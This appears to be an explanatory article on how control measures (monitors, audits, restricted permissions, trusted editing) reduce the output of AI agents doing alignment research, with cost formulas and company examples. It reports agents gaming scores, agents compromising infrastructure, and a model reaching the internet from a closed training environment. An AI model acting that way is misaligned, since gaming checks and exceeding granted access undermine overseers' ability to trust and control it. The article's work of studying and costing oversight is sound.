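# The productivity cost of control measures on automated alignment research

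## Automated alignment research and the measures that restrain it

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave the way people intend. Much of it is experimental. Researchers take a model with a known fault, such as a tendency to lie under pressure, change how they train it, and test whether the fault shrinks. AI agents are models that pursue a goal over many steps, writing and running programs as they go. By 2026 they could do some of this work from first idea to final report. An agent that does so with little human help is called an automated alignment researcher, or AAR.

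The companies that run such agents do not fully trust them, so they inspect their work, discard or rewrite parts of it, and block the agents' access to some data and machines. Such a restriction or check is a control measure if it is meant to work even when the AI system has bad aims. Control measures take up time, computing power and people's attention, which can reduce the amount of useful research produced.

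### One cycle of research

One example of alignment research is reducing sycophancy, a chat model's tendency to give in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth. A researcher starts with an idea, often from earlier papers, such as that the model might give in less if it is trained further on its own answers in which it didn't give in. The researcher then writes code to produce those answers, sort them and feed them to the model. Specialised chips run the training, which adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A training run can take half an hour for a small model and far longer for a large one.

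The researcher then evaluates the new model by comparing its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, with those from before training. A second set of tests checks whether training has made the model worse at mathematics or at following instructions. The researcher writes up the method and result in enough detail for someone else to repeat the experiment, and the result usually suggests what to try next.

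These steps depend on one another. A bug in the code wastes the training run, and a faulty benchmark gives misleading results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of how the company's researchers use agents, notes that a failure at any step can hold back the whole loop. A delay at any step can do the same, which is one reason a check on a single step can delay the research by more than the minutes the check takes.

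### Anthropic's two experiments

In April 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an experiment in which agents ran this cycle by themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the agents the open problem of training a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains that the weak teacher stands in for people and the strong student for future systems that outperform them. In this experiment the teacher had half a billion weights and the student four billion, and both were small models that anyone can download. The student had to learn to judge which of two chat replies was better.

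Wen and colleagues measured success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the student reaches when it learns from correct answers instead of the teacher's guesses. A PGR of 0 means the student scored no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it reached the ceiling. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 65% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.25.

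Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was 0.23. Then nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 took over. Each had a sandbox (a closed-off workspace), a forum for sharing findings, a store for code, and a remote server that scored each attempt. Each also received a different, deliberately vague starting direction. They reached 0.97 in five more days, using a total of 800 agent-hours. Their work cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or roughly $22 per agent-hour.

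It is less clear how well the methods carried over to other tasks and models. The best one scored 0.94 on a mathematics task and 0.47 on a coding task. The runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' stronger ideas, which had scored 0.78 on the small models, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect that their simple scoring method was at fault, and they tested only that one idea, so the trial is weak evidence either way. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, a news report on the study, put more weight on the admission that agents tend to exploit quirks of the particular models and data they are given. This matters for measuring the output of automated research, because a high score on a small model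 is not yet a result that others can use.

In preliminary trials, the agents did worse when the researchers prescribed a workflow of ideas first, then a plan, then code. Without one, they ran small trial experiments before committing to large ones. A prescribed workflow is not a control measure, and a monitor can read an agent's code without restricting how it plans. Still, the trials are early evidence that limits on how an agent works can worsen its results as well as slow it down.

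The second experiment, from August 2026, was broader. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents to work on ten faults, one at a time: sycophancy, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, power seeking, reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants), concealing uncertainty, giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into harmful answers), and obeying instructions hidden in the data it processes. For each fault, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel until progress stalled or 48 hours had passed.

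Each of the five agents repeated the same loop. It read the survey and the leaderboard, chose a method, and wrote a short paper describing it before it had any results. A monitor, another copy of the same model, read the code and approved or rejected it. After approval, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and a separate evaluator scored the outcome. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method closed. It then took the geometric mean of these fractions across the three to five benchmarks for each fault, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that clearly damaged general ability was disqualified, whatever its safety score.

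The share of the gap closed by the best methods ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. For each of the ten faults, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they beat the untrained model in nearly all of the simulated conversations that Chen and colleagues used as a further test.

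For comparison, 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each to devise a method. All of them had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. They supplied 30 ideas covering seven faults. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after searching for 6.4 hours on average. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six human proposals closed 20% on average.

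Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The humans never saw a score and could not revise their ideas, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, which makes it too high because the measurements are noisy. In a more informative comparison from the same study, thirty new agent runs that started from the human ideas did about as well as thirty that chose their own direction, so on problems of this kind the agents gained nothing measurable from an expert's starting point.

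Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the agents' set-up one at a time, using sycophancy as the test case. Removing the shared forum reduced the share of the gap closed from 23.3% to 17.1%, and removing the literature survey reduced it from 29.4% to 20.7%. Cutting off internet access made no detectable difference. Each condition had only one run, so this is only tentative evidence that some kinds of access matter far more to the work than others.

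An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers received $150. The $4 covers only the fee for running the model and not the chips for the experiments, which is part of why it is so far below April's $22. An hour of a human expert's time costs as much as running the model for 37 hours, so a check that needs an expert can easily cost more than the work it checks.

Anthropic also tried the approach on one of its own large models, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a somewhat less capable model, worked on it for about 60 hours. It tested more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. Its best solution used about 2,400 training examples. This result is more promising for practical use than the April trial, but it covers only the ten faults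 under study, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

Both experiments used problems that a computer can score. Much alignment research can't be scored this way, and agents have a poorer record on such work. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay from a team based at Princeton, describes a test in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The papers' original authors reviewed what the agents wrote and rejected both attempts. The agents had proposed promising directions, then dropped them based on poor data. The test covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the attempts. Still, the result suggests that the output of an AAR is much easier to count in some parts of the field than in others.

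### How much work agents already do

Outside experiments like these, agents have become part of everyday research at the large AI companies. OpenAI publishes the most detailed figures, which cover its whole research organisation, including alignment. Until June 2026, its agents ran for fewer hours than its people worked. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives an October average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, eleven times the earlier level of about half a day.

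Running time is not output. A closer measure is how often agents finish a task without help, and OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), from November, estimates this from March to October:

| Human time the task would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Part of the rise may come from people learning which tasks to give to agents, since the mix of tasks changed over those months. The type of task matters at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs, but in only 35% when launching them and 25% when writing code for the systems that serve models to users. A Russian-language news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives OpenAI's figures for two more types of task, 72% for answering technical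 questions and 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested. The low rate for building environments matters for alignment research, which relies heavily on good tests. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists success rates for broader categories between August and October, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

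People therefore still spend much of their time steering and correcting the agents. In the first half of the year, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and TechRadar reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to fix. Even so, researchers value the agents highly. OpenAI asked 101 of its staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. These hypothetical trades give a rough idea of what a company would lose by switching its agents off altogether, and control measures put some fraction of that value at risk.

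### Why restrain a system that may be harmless

A developer cannot be certain from an agent's written output and scores how it would act if it expected nobody to notice. An agent with bad aims would have good reason to behave well under observation, so a trustworthy agent and an untrustworthy one could both have clean records. Developers use control measures because they cannot yet rule out that an agent is hostile, even if they do not believe it is.

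A mistake or deliberate distortion in alignment research can also spread further than in other research, because alignment research produces training methods and tests for other models. A wrong result that looks right may shape the next model and weaken the tests that would have exposed the problem. Chen and colleagues, citing Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, point out that the danger is greatest on tasks that are hard to supervise, where flawed human judgement lets errors pass.

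Agents can also cause trouble without an elaborate plan. In the April experiment, some agents found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, and Anthropic disqualified those entries. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of the August runs. They warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined agent could do more damage. OpenAI tightened controls on its research environment in July 2026 after agents compromised part of its infrastructure, and it says that more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

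Wen and colleagues argue against leaving alignment research to people alone because the field has far more promising directions than researchers to pursue them, and OpenAI argues that automated research could help solve alignment. If AI agents speed up the development of more capable models while safety work continues at a human pace, safety work will fall further behind. Restraining the agents is a compromise between doing without them and trusting them fully, and its appeal depends on how much work they can still do under the restraints.

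### Four kinds of control measure

Most control measures start with monitoring, an automated check of what an agent does or writes that raises an alert when something looks wrong. In auditing, a person or a trusted model reviews selected work more closely. A trusted model is one that its developer is confident will not deliberately cause harm, and it is usually weaker than the agent. In the August experiment, a monitor scanned the record of every run, and Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each suspicious record in full. The agents were copies of the same model, so a developer who seriously doubted that they could be trusted would want a different reviewer.

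Resampling means asking a model for another answer, either to replace its first one or to use alongside it. Chen and colleagues did this for a purpose unrelated to safety. In two extra runs, they accepted a proposed method only if a judging model found it novel enough, and otherwise the agent had to propose another. A developer worried about sabotage could do the same with a judge that looks for suspicious code, though in both cases the rejected proposals cost money to generate.

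Restricted permissions limit the data, tools, networks, computing and actions available to an agent. Wen and colleagues removed the correct answers from the agents' sandboxes and let the agents obtain scores only through a remote server. In August, the operating system blocked the agents from accessing the unseen benchmark, so nobody had to rely on their good behaviour.

With trusted editing, a trusted model or a person rewrites doubtful work before anyone uses it. If an agent submits a 400-line evaluation script and a monitor flags the 20 lines that select the test questions, a trusted model could rewrite only those 20 lines. The developer keeps most of the agent's work, but the trusted model is weaker than the agent, which limits the quality of the new lines.

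Several of these examples come from researchers who mainly wanted valid results. Careful scientists hide test data and review code even when they trust everyone involved, so some of the productivity lost to a control measure would be lost in good research anyway.

### What the restraints might cost

Productivity here means useful output, which is research results that are valid and that others can build on. Code written and experiments run do not count on their own. Output retained, or R, is the useful output with control measures divided by the useful output without them, and the output loss is 1 − R. If a team of agents would produce ten useful results a month without control measures and produces seven with them, R is 0.7 and the output loss is 30%. Neither of Anthropic's experiments was designed to measure how large this loss is in practice, for each measure or for several at once.

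The loss could grow until controlled automation is no longer worth running. The break-even point is the output loss at which the controlled model produces no more than the developer's best alternative, such as human researchers or a weaker model that needs fewer checks. In the example, the model would produce ten useful results a month without controls. If the best alternative produced six, the break-even point would be 40%, and the team losing 30% would still have reason to run the model with controls. More capable agents could produce more than ten results, which would raise the break-even point. They could also be harder to trust and so need more checks, which would increase the loss. If the loss grew faster than the break-even point and overtook it, developers would have reason to abandon controlled automation or loosen the controls, even though the controls still worked.

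## How delays, blocked work and extra computing reduce research output

How much a control measure reduces research output depends on which input it uses up and whether the research was short of that input. If an agent's experiments take an hour and each one needs a half-hour review, the reviews take up a third of the agent's time. If the agent would have spent that half-hour waiting for a chip anyway, the review doesn't reduce its output. To estimate R, it helps to separate the ways output is lost. *Control Tax* (Terekhov, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "control tax" for the operational and financial cost of adding control measures to an AI system, which is what the developer spends, whereas R describes the research that remains.

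### Five losses, and one that leaves no record

Checks use computing. A monitor is itself a model running on chips, and the developer could have used those chips for experiments.

Checks also delay work, but an agent waiting for approval loses only the time it can't fill with other tasks. Computing can be switched to other work too. In August 2026, new security rules limited where OpenAI could run its Astra model. OpenAI reports that over the following week, the computing allotted to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) fell by 59%, but the amount going to other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the fall. The replacement work was probably worth somewhat less, since researchers had presumably given it lower priority.

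Control measures block some useful work. A monitor may reject a harmless program, or a rule may forbid a dataset that an experiment needs. Blocking an experiment that would have failed anyway doesn't reduce research output, and it frees a chip for other work.

Work that passes the control measures may still be worse than it would have been without them. A weaker model may have rewritten part of it, or the agent may have picked a cruder method because the better one needed special permission.

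Building the controls also takes work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), an August account of tighter security in the company's research environment, mentions substantial engineering work, "great cost and delays", and a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release. A significant number of workloads were still waiting to move to the new environment, although OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first. A one-off loss like this matters less the longer the controls stay in use, since two weeks without output is 15% of a quarter's research but 4% of a year's.

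Besides causing these five losses, the rules make some work so awkward that nobody attempts it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes staff using Claude for jobs that would not otherwise have been done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. If each fix had required a separate approval, the engineer might never have started, and the logs would have contained no blocked request. Staff are likely to drop such projects first when the rules tighten, because nobody is waiting for them, but the fall in errors shows that they can be valuable.

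### The formula

Suppose a team of agents has a fixed computing budget, and each agent repeats a research cycle that takes T hours from idea to result. The team's output over a given period is the product of four factors, all of which control measures can reduce: the number of agents, the number of cycles each one completes, the share of results that aren't blocked, and the average value of a result.

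- If checks add a fraction m to the computing each agent needs, the same budget supports only 1/(1+m) as many agents.
- If each cycle includes a delay of d hours that the agent can't fill with other work, a cycle takes T + d hours, and each agent completes T/(T+d) as many.
- If the checks wrongly block a share b of the useful work, 1 − b gets through.
- If the remaining work keeps a fraction q of its quality, its value falls to q.

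Dividing output with control measures by output without them gives

R = 1/(1+m) × T/(T+d) × (1 − b) × q

The first factor applies only when computing is the bottleneck, the input that limits the pace of the whole process. A team with idle chips can run its monitors on them without losing research output, so its m is zero however much computing the monitors use.

The formula leaves out set-up time and work that people never attempt. A team that loses two weeks of a year to set-up can multiply R by 50/52. If the rules deter people from a tenth of the projects they would otherwise have started, and those projects would have been of average value, R falls by a further 10%. The share of projects deterred is much harder to estimate than set-up time, because it depends on what people would have done without the rules.

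### An example based on the August runs

Anthropic's August 2026 experiment provides realistic values for T. Five agents worked on each fault for at most 48 hours, or 240 agent-hours per fault. Chen and colleagues count 1,601 proposed methods over the ten faults, an average of about 160 per fault, ranging from 44 for reward hacking to 221 for sycophancy. Each cycle therefore took roughly 1.5 hours. Training took about 30 minutes of that and evaluation up to another 30, which left around half an hour for reading, planning, coding and approval. Some runs stopped early, so the true cycle was probably a little shorter. A monitor approved the code in these runs, but for simplicity the example treats them as the uncontrolled case.

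The value m = 0.2 comes from OpenAI, which puts monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference computing it covers (inference means running a model, as opposed to training it). The other three values are assumptions. The delay, d = 0.5 hours, borrows from an OpenAI rule under which staff have 30 minutes to establish that a highest-priority alert is a false alarm, and otherwise should pause the activity. For blocked work and quality, b = 0.05 and q = 0.95 are round numbers with no measurement behind them. Then

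R = 1/1.2 × 1.5/2 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.56

The team loses 44% of its output. This is less than the 52% sum of the four separate losses (17%, 25%, 5% and 5%) because each loss applies only to the output left after the others. If the agents fill every wait with equally useful work, d is zero and R rises to about 0.75.

Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter most:

| Change from the example | R |
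|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| Agents fill the whole wait | 0.75 |
| Only one cycle in ten has a half-hour wait (d = 0.05) | 0.73 |
| Monitoring adds 10% to total computing (m = 0.1) | 0.62 |
| Each cycle takes 8 hours | 0.71 |
| Each cycle takes 30 minutes | 0.38 |

The example's assumption about delay is pessimistic, because it imposes a half-hour wait on every cycle. OpenAI's rule applies only after an alert, and work can continue while staff investigate. The assumption about computing is also pessimistic. Research agents use chips to train experimental models as well as for their own inference, and a monitor that reads an agent's work adds only to inference. If inference made up half of a team's computing, a 20% increase in inference would add 10% to the total, as in the fourth row of the table.

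The last two rows differ only in experiment length. A fixed wait is a small part of an eight-hour cycle but half of the total when the experiment takes 30 minutes, so the same rule can be tolerable for one team and severely slow another in the same company.

### Why the same delay can cost nothing or nearly everything

Computer designers have long used Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, to describe the limits of speeding up one part of a process. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to AI agents. If agents can share out a fraction p of the work and the rest has to happen in sequence, then N agents speed up the whole by

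S(N) = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

and even an unlimited number of agents cannot push the speed-up past 1/(1 − p).

Suppose a project needs ten days of human work, with eight spent on coding and experiments and two on deciding what to test and judging the results. If agents do the coding and experiments ten times as fast, the project takes 2.8 days. It can't take less than two days, however fast the agents become.

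A half-day review lengthens the all-human project from 10 days to 10.5 and reduces output by 5%. It lengthens the project with agents from 2.8 days to 3.3 and reduces output by 15%. If agents also took over the deciding and judging at ten times human speed, the review would lengthen the project from one day to one and a half and reduce output by 33%. The loss grows because the review stays the same length while the rest of the work gets shorter. At the extreme, an agent that needs two minutes to make and test a small change and then waits half an hour for approval spends 94% of its time waiting.

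At the other extreme, a delay may not reduce output at all. If ten agents share chips that are always busy, one agent's wait lets another agent's experiment start sooner, and the number of experiments stays the same. *The Novelty Bottleneck* also mentions Gustafson's law, which says that people often use extra processors to take on more problems instead of finishing a fixed problem sooner. A team with many open projects can use its processors on the others while one is under review, so it loses less to delay than a team with a single urgent project.

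A control measure reduces research output most when it uses the resource that is currently the bottleneck, and the bottleneck can change. Anthropic found that human code review became a bottleneck once its staff began to produce more code with Claude's help. It also had far more new ideas and tools than it could pursue. A company in that position loses more research to another hour of human review per project than to another hour of chip time. OpenAI expects researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects computing to limit research more as other bottlenecks ease.

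*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists human labour, computing for experiments, computing for inference, and data as possible bottlenecks in AI research as a whole. How much a shortage of any one input slows research depends on whether the inputs are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, a team short of chips can choose its experiments more carefully and lose little, but if they are complements, extra thinking is nearly useless without the chips to test the resulting ideas.

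The evidence is divided on how easily computing and research labour can replace each other. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated that they were strong substitutes in one model, but strong complements in a second model that accounted for the growing demands of the largest experiments. If the second result holds, each hour of chip time spent on monitoring is an hour lost to research, while an idle agent reduces output little because more agents could not have run more experiments. This seems more relevant to alignment work on a company's largest models than to work like the August runs, where each experiment needed one chip for about half an hour.

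### When only the best result counts

So far, losing 44% of the attempts has counted as losing 44% of the output. That is reasonable if every attempt has some value, but often the developer doesn't need 160 ways to reduce sycophancy, only one that works. *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, a study of group creativity by Karan Girotra, Christian Terwiesch and Karl Ulrich, points out that earlier research judged groups by the number or average quality of their ideas, although most organisations are looking for a few great ones.

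Suppose the quality of each attempt is an independent draw from a bell curve. As the number of attempts n increases, the average gap between the best attempt and the mean grows very slowly, measured in standard deviations (a measure of how widely the attempts vary). For large n, the quality of the best attempt follows a Gumbel distribution, and in the simulations in *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) the fit was already close at 32 draws.

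With R at 0.56, and with the quality loss also counted as lost attempts, the team makes 90 useful attempts instead of 160. The best of 160 attempts is about 2.67 standard deviations above the average attempt, and the best of 90 is about 2.47 above it. Losing 44% of the attempts therefore reduces the best attempt's advantage over the average by less than 8%.

The 8% figure depends heavily on the assumption that the quality of ideas follows a bell curve. If a few ideas are vastly better than the rest, the distribution has a heavy tail, and the expected quality of the best idea grows as a power of the number of attempts, as summarized in *Generative models versus underlying symmetries to explain biological pattern* (2014). If it grows as the square root, going from 160 attempts to 90 lowers it by 25%. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) proves a general theorem that relates the best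 of n draws to n and the shape of the tail. A developer would need some idea of that shape for alignment methods before relying on the 8% figure.

The August runs suggest that losing some attempts reduces the final result fairly little on this kind of problem. On sycophancy, the best of the first 150 methods closed 23.3% of the safety gap, and the best of all 221 closed 26.4%. Stopping at 150 would have cut the number of attempts by a third and the result by about 12%. Chen and colleagues also ran twelve agents for a week on each of two much larger models, scoring ten kinds of harmful behaviour together. On the model with 72 billion weights, the agents submitted 227 trained models, and none of the last 112 beat the best earlier one. On the model with 32 billion weights, the best score was 18.3 by the third day and 21.6 by the seventh, so the last four days added less than a sixth of the final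 score.

Some of the gain from later attempts may be luck, since the scores are noisy. Chen and colleagues tested methods from different leaderboard ranks in simulated conversations. The middle-ranked method against hidden instructions improved the score by 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the winner. On deception, the middle-ranked method did about as well as the winner. They tested only four methods for each fault and present the pattern as an open question.

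In Girotra and colleagues' theory, the quality of a group's best idea depends on the number of ideas, their average quality, how much their quality varies, and how well the group can recognise the good ones. Control measures could therefore cause a loss that a count of attempts would miss. If they lead agents to propose safer, more conventional methods that pass review easily, the spread in quality narrows. A 10% narrower spread reduces the best attempt's advantage over the average by 10%, which is a larger loss than when the team's attempts fall from 160 to 90.

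When attempts are independent, a team can make up for lost ones by paying for more agents. To make up for an R of 0.56, the team needs nine agents instead of five. At $4 an hour each, the four extra agents cost about $770 over 48 hours, plus the cost of their chips. This works only while the new agents have new things to try. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two teams doing the same research are worth hardly more than one, and that copies of the same model tend to share the same biases.

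### When each result builds on the last

In much research, each step depends on the one before. A researcher finds out why a training method fails, uses the answer to design a better test, and uses the test to find the next problem. Trammell calls one part of this dependence "serial depth": some computations have to wait for earlier ones, and more chips allow more lines of experiments without making any single line shorter. Adding agents can't make up for a delay between steps.

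An agent with a 1.5-hour cycle can complete 32 consecutive steps in 48 hours, or the equivalent of 18 when R is 0.56. If each step improves the result by 5% of its current value, 32 steps multiply the starting value by 4.8 and 18 steps multiply it by 2.4. The gain falls from 3.8 to 1.4 times the starting value, a loss of 63%. At 10% per step, the loss is 77%. Both percentages are illustrative, and research rarely improves at a steady rate. If each step were harder than the one before, the loss would be smaller and could fall below 44%, the share of steps lost.

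The effect of blocked work also compounds. If b is 0.05, a single experiment has a 95% chance of getting through, but a project that needs ten experiments in sequence, with no way around a blocked one, has about a 60% chance of being completed.

The August runs lie somewhere between the two cases. The agents tried many separate methods, but they also extended one another's code through the shared forum. If every result reached the forum half an hour late, the other agents would make some of their choices without it, so a delay to one agent would also lower the quality of what the others tried.

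### Where the formula fails

The formula multiplies its four factors as if they were independent, but they often aren't. The clearest case is blocked work, because 1 − b describes the loss only if blocked work is about as valuable as the rest. In a separate test on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues forbade everything except supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. The agents were free to generate their own examples, and they proposed more methods than in any other sycophancy run in the comparison. Yet their best result closed only 4.5% of the safety gap, 83% less than the 26.4% closed without the ban. Allowing one more technique, which trains the model to stay close to a frozen copy of itself, raised the figure to 18.7%. Each version had only one run on one fault, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, but the differences are large enough to take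 seriously. A rule that forbids a few techniques can reduce research output more than one that randomly rejects half of all proposals, if the forbidden techniques include the one that works.

Blocking can also improve quality. When Chen and colleagues filtered proposals for novelty, the best sycophancy score was 34%, compared with 23% without the filter after a similar number of methods. The power-seeking score stayed at 41%. Rejection pushed the agents away from their usual approaches. The new sycophancy method did worse in simulated conversations, so the higher score was not a clear gain. Still, a developer who assumed that every rejection reduces output would have wrongly predicted a lower sycophancy score.

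Computing and delay also affect each other. A larger monitor may take longer to run, and a developer can often shorten the delay by running it on more chips, which lowers d and raises m. If the monitor runs on the agent's own chips before each experiment, a cycle takes 1.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 = 2.3 hours, and R in the example is 0.59 instead of 0.56.

An agent can fill the wait for review by starting its next attempt, but it must then choose that attempt without knowing how the last one went. This hardly matters in a search among independent ideas. In cumulative work, the agent may save the half-hour but waste the attempt, in which case both d and q fall.

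Multiplying the factors can also count a loss that doesn't reduce output. If computing is scarce and agents are plentiful, other agents can use the chips during a wait, so the delay factor should be left out and R in the example is 0.75. If agents' time is scarce and chips stand idle, the factor for the monitor's computing should be left out and R is 0.68. R is 0.56 only when a waiting agent leaves its share of the computing unused and the monitor takes computing that research needed. A team can tell which case applies by checking whether its chips sit idle while its agents wait.

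## Monitoring and auditing: computing, false alarms and reviewers' time

Suppose an agent working on sycophancy writes a training script that opens a file it has never used before. A monitor flags the script and passes it to a more capable model, which can't explain the file and alerts a member of staff, who finds that it contains practice questions. The agent has done nothing wrong, but the false alarm has used some computing, 15 minutes of an expert's time and perhaps some of the agent's own time. The total used at each stage is the amount used per check multiplied by the number of checks. Automated checks use little computing each but run constantly, while human checks are much less frequent but each takes valuable time from experts, who are hard to find.

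### The computing bill

OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it covers. For all models at least as capable as one called Sol, the monitoring then covered reinforcement learning and evaluations in which they could use tools, such as a program that runs code. From 7 August it also covered everything else that Astra did with tools. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company treats this as an internal research expense and won't bill customers for it.

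OpenAI added that the cost varies substantially between workloads. One likely reason is that the monitoring has several layers, which NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes based on an account the company published in October. In the first layer, small classifiers called activation probes scan the model's internal activity. Anything they flag, plus a random 5% of what they let through, goes to a reviewer model, which reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions. If the reviewer also flags the activity, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code to test its explanation. The most advanced reinforcement learning runs and all internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, go straight to the reviewer.

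Invented but plausible prices show how much the first layer can save. Suppose the probes add 1% to the inference cost of each step, the reviewer adds 10% for each step it reads, and an investigation costs five times as much as the step that prompted it. Suppose also that the reviewer reads 6% of steps and sends 1% of those to an investigator. Monitoring then adds 1% + 0.6% + 0.3%, or about 2%. Without the probes, the reviewer reads every step and still sends 1% to an investigator, so monitoring adds 10% + 5%, or 15%.

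Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, report that Anthropic reduced the extra computing for the classifiers that screen its models' conversations for misuse from 23% to about 1%. It did this by running a light check on everything and a heavier one only on what the light check flagged. The saving may be smaller for research agents. Their work is full of unusual code and strange model behaviour, so a light check would probably flag more of it. At OpenAI, an automated alignment researcher working through Codex would also skip the lightest layer.

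The 20% monitoring overhead applies only to the inference that OpenAI monitors, so it doesn't mean a 20% loss of research. The company has not disclosed what share of its total computing that inference represents. If it monitored a third of its inference, and inference made up half of its computing, the overhead would be about 3% of the total. That would reduce research only if computing were the bottleneck. Some of the monitoring also produces material for research. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language report on the October account, mentions a separate investigator that looks for behaviour worth studying, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how researchers track the monitors' flags during training to see when a fault appears.

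Monitoring could still use more computing even if the 20% rate doesn't change. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) extends monitoring of the company's most advanced models to all internal uses that involve tools. In August, chief executive Sam Altman had already said, in an interview quoted on the blog thezvi, that OpenAI had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring systems, but he didn't say how much went to each. The split matters to alignment researchers because the research share adds to their computing, while the monitoring share may compete with it.

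### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the alert gets the highest priority and pages the safety, security and research teams. They should pause the activity unless they can clear it within the next 30 minutes, so a harmless experiment can be stopped because nobody could explain it in time.

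If the staff clear the alert, the research loses no running time, though the alert still interrupts the work of people from three teams. If they don't, the loss depends on how long the pause lasts and how much work stops. Suppose they fail to clear one alert in ten, and each pause lasts six hours. Each agent involved then loses an average of 0.6 hours of running time per alert, which adds up to three agent-hours for a team of five agents and 600 for an activity that involves a thousand. A developer can reduce this loss by designing its systems so that staff can stop one agent without stopping the others.

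A real alert in September 2026 was handled faster than the limits require. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system took no more than 15 minutes to flag a model that had reached the internet from a closed training environment. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. Diario TI adds that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models while it strengthened the containment. The repair was the slow and expensive part, but because the alarm was genuine, the pause shouldn't be counted as time lost to false alarms.

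### Many harmless actions, a small error rate

An agent takes so many actions that even an accurate monitor will raise false alarms regularly. In the example based on Anthropic's August experiment, the five agents work for a total of 240 hours. At one action a minute, they take 14,400 actions. A monitor that wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand would raise about 14 false alarms.

If each false alarm stops one agent for half an hour, the team loses about seven agent-hours, or 3% of its time. If each one stops all five agents, it loses 36 agent-hours, or 15%. Reviewing the alerts at 15 minutes each also takes somebody 3.6 hours, which costs $540 at the $150 an hour that Anthropic's human researchers received in August.

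The load on reviewers grows with the number of agents. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering in August, according to Mediafax's *Claude, asistentul AI creat de Anthropic, își va dezvolta următorul model*, a Romanian report that draws on the Associated Press. If each worked for eight hours a day at one action a minute, they would take 14.4 million actions a day, a thousand times as many as in the example. The same monitor would raise 14,400 false alarms a day. Reviewing them would take 3,600 hours, or a full day's work for 450 people. A team of ten could review 320 alerts a day, so they could keep up only if the monitor wrongly flagged no more than about one harmless action in 45,000.

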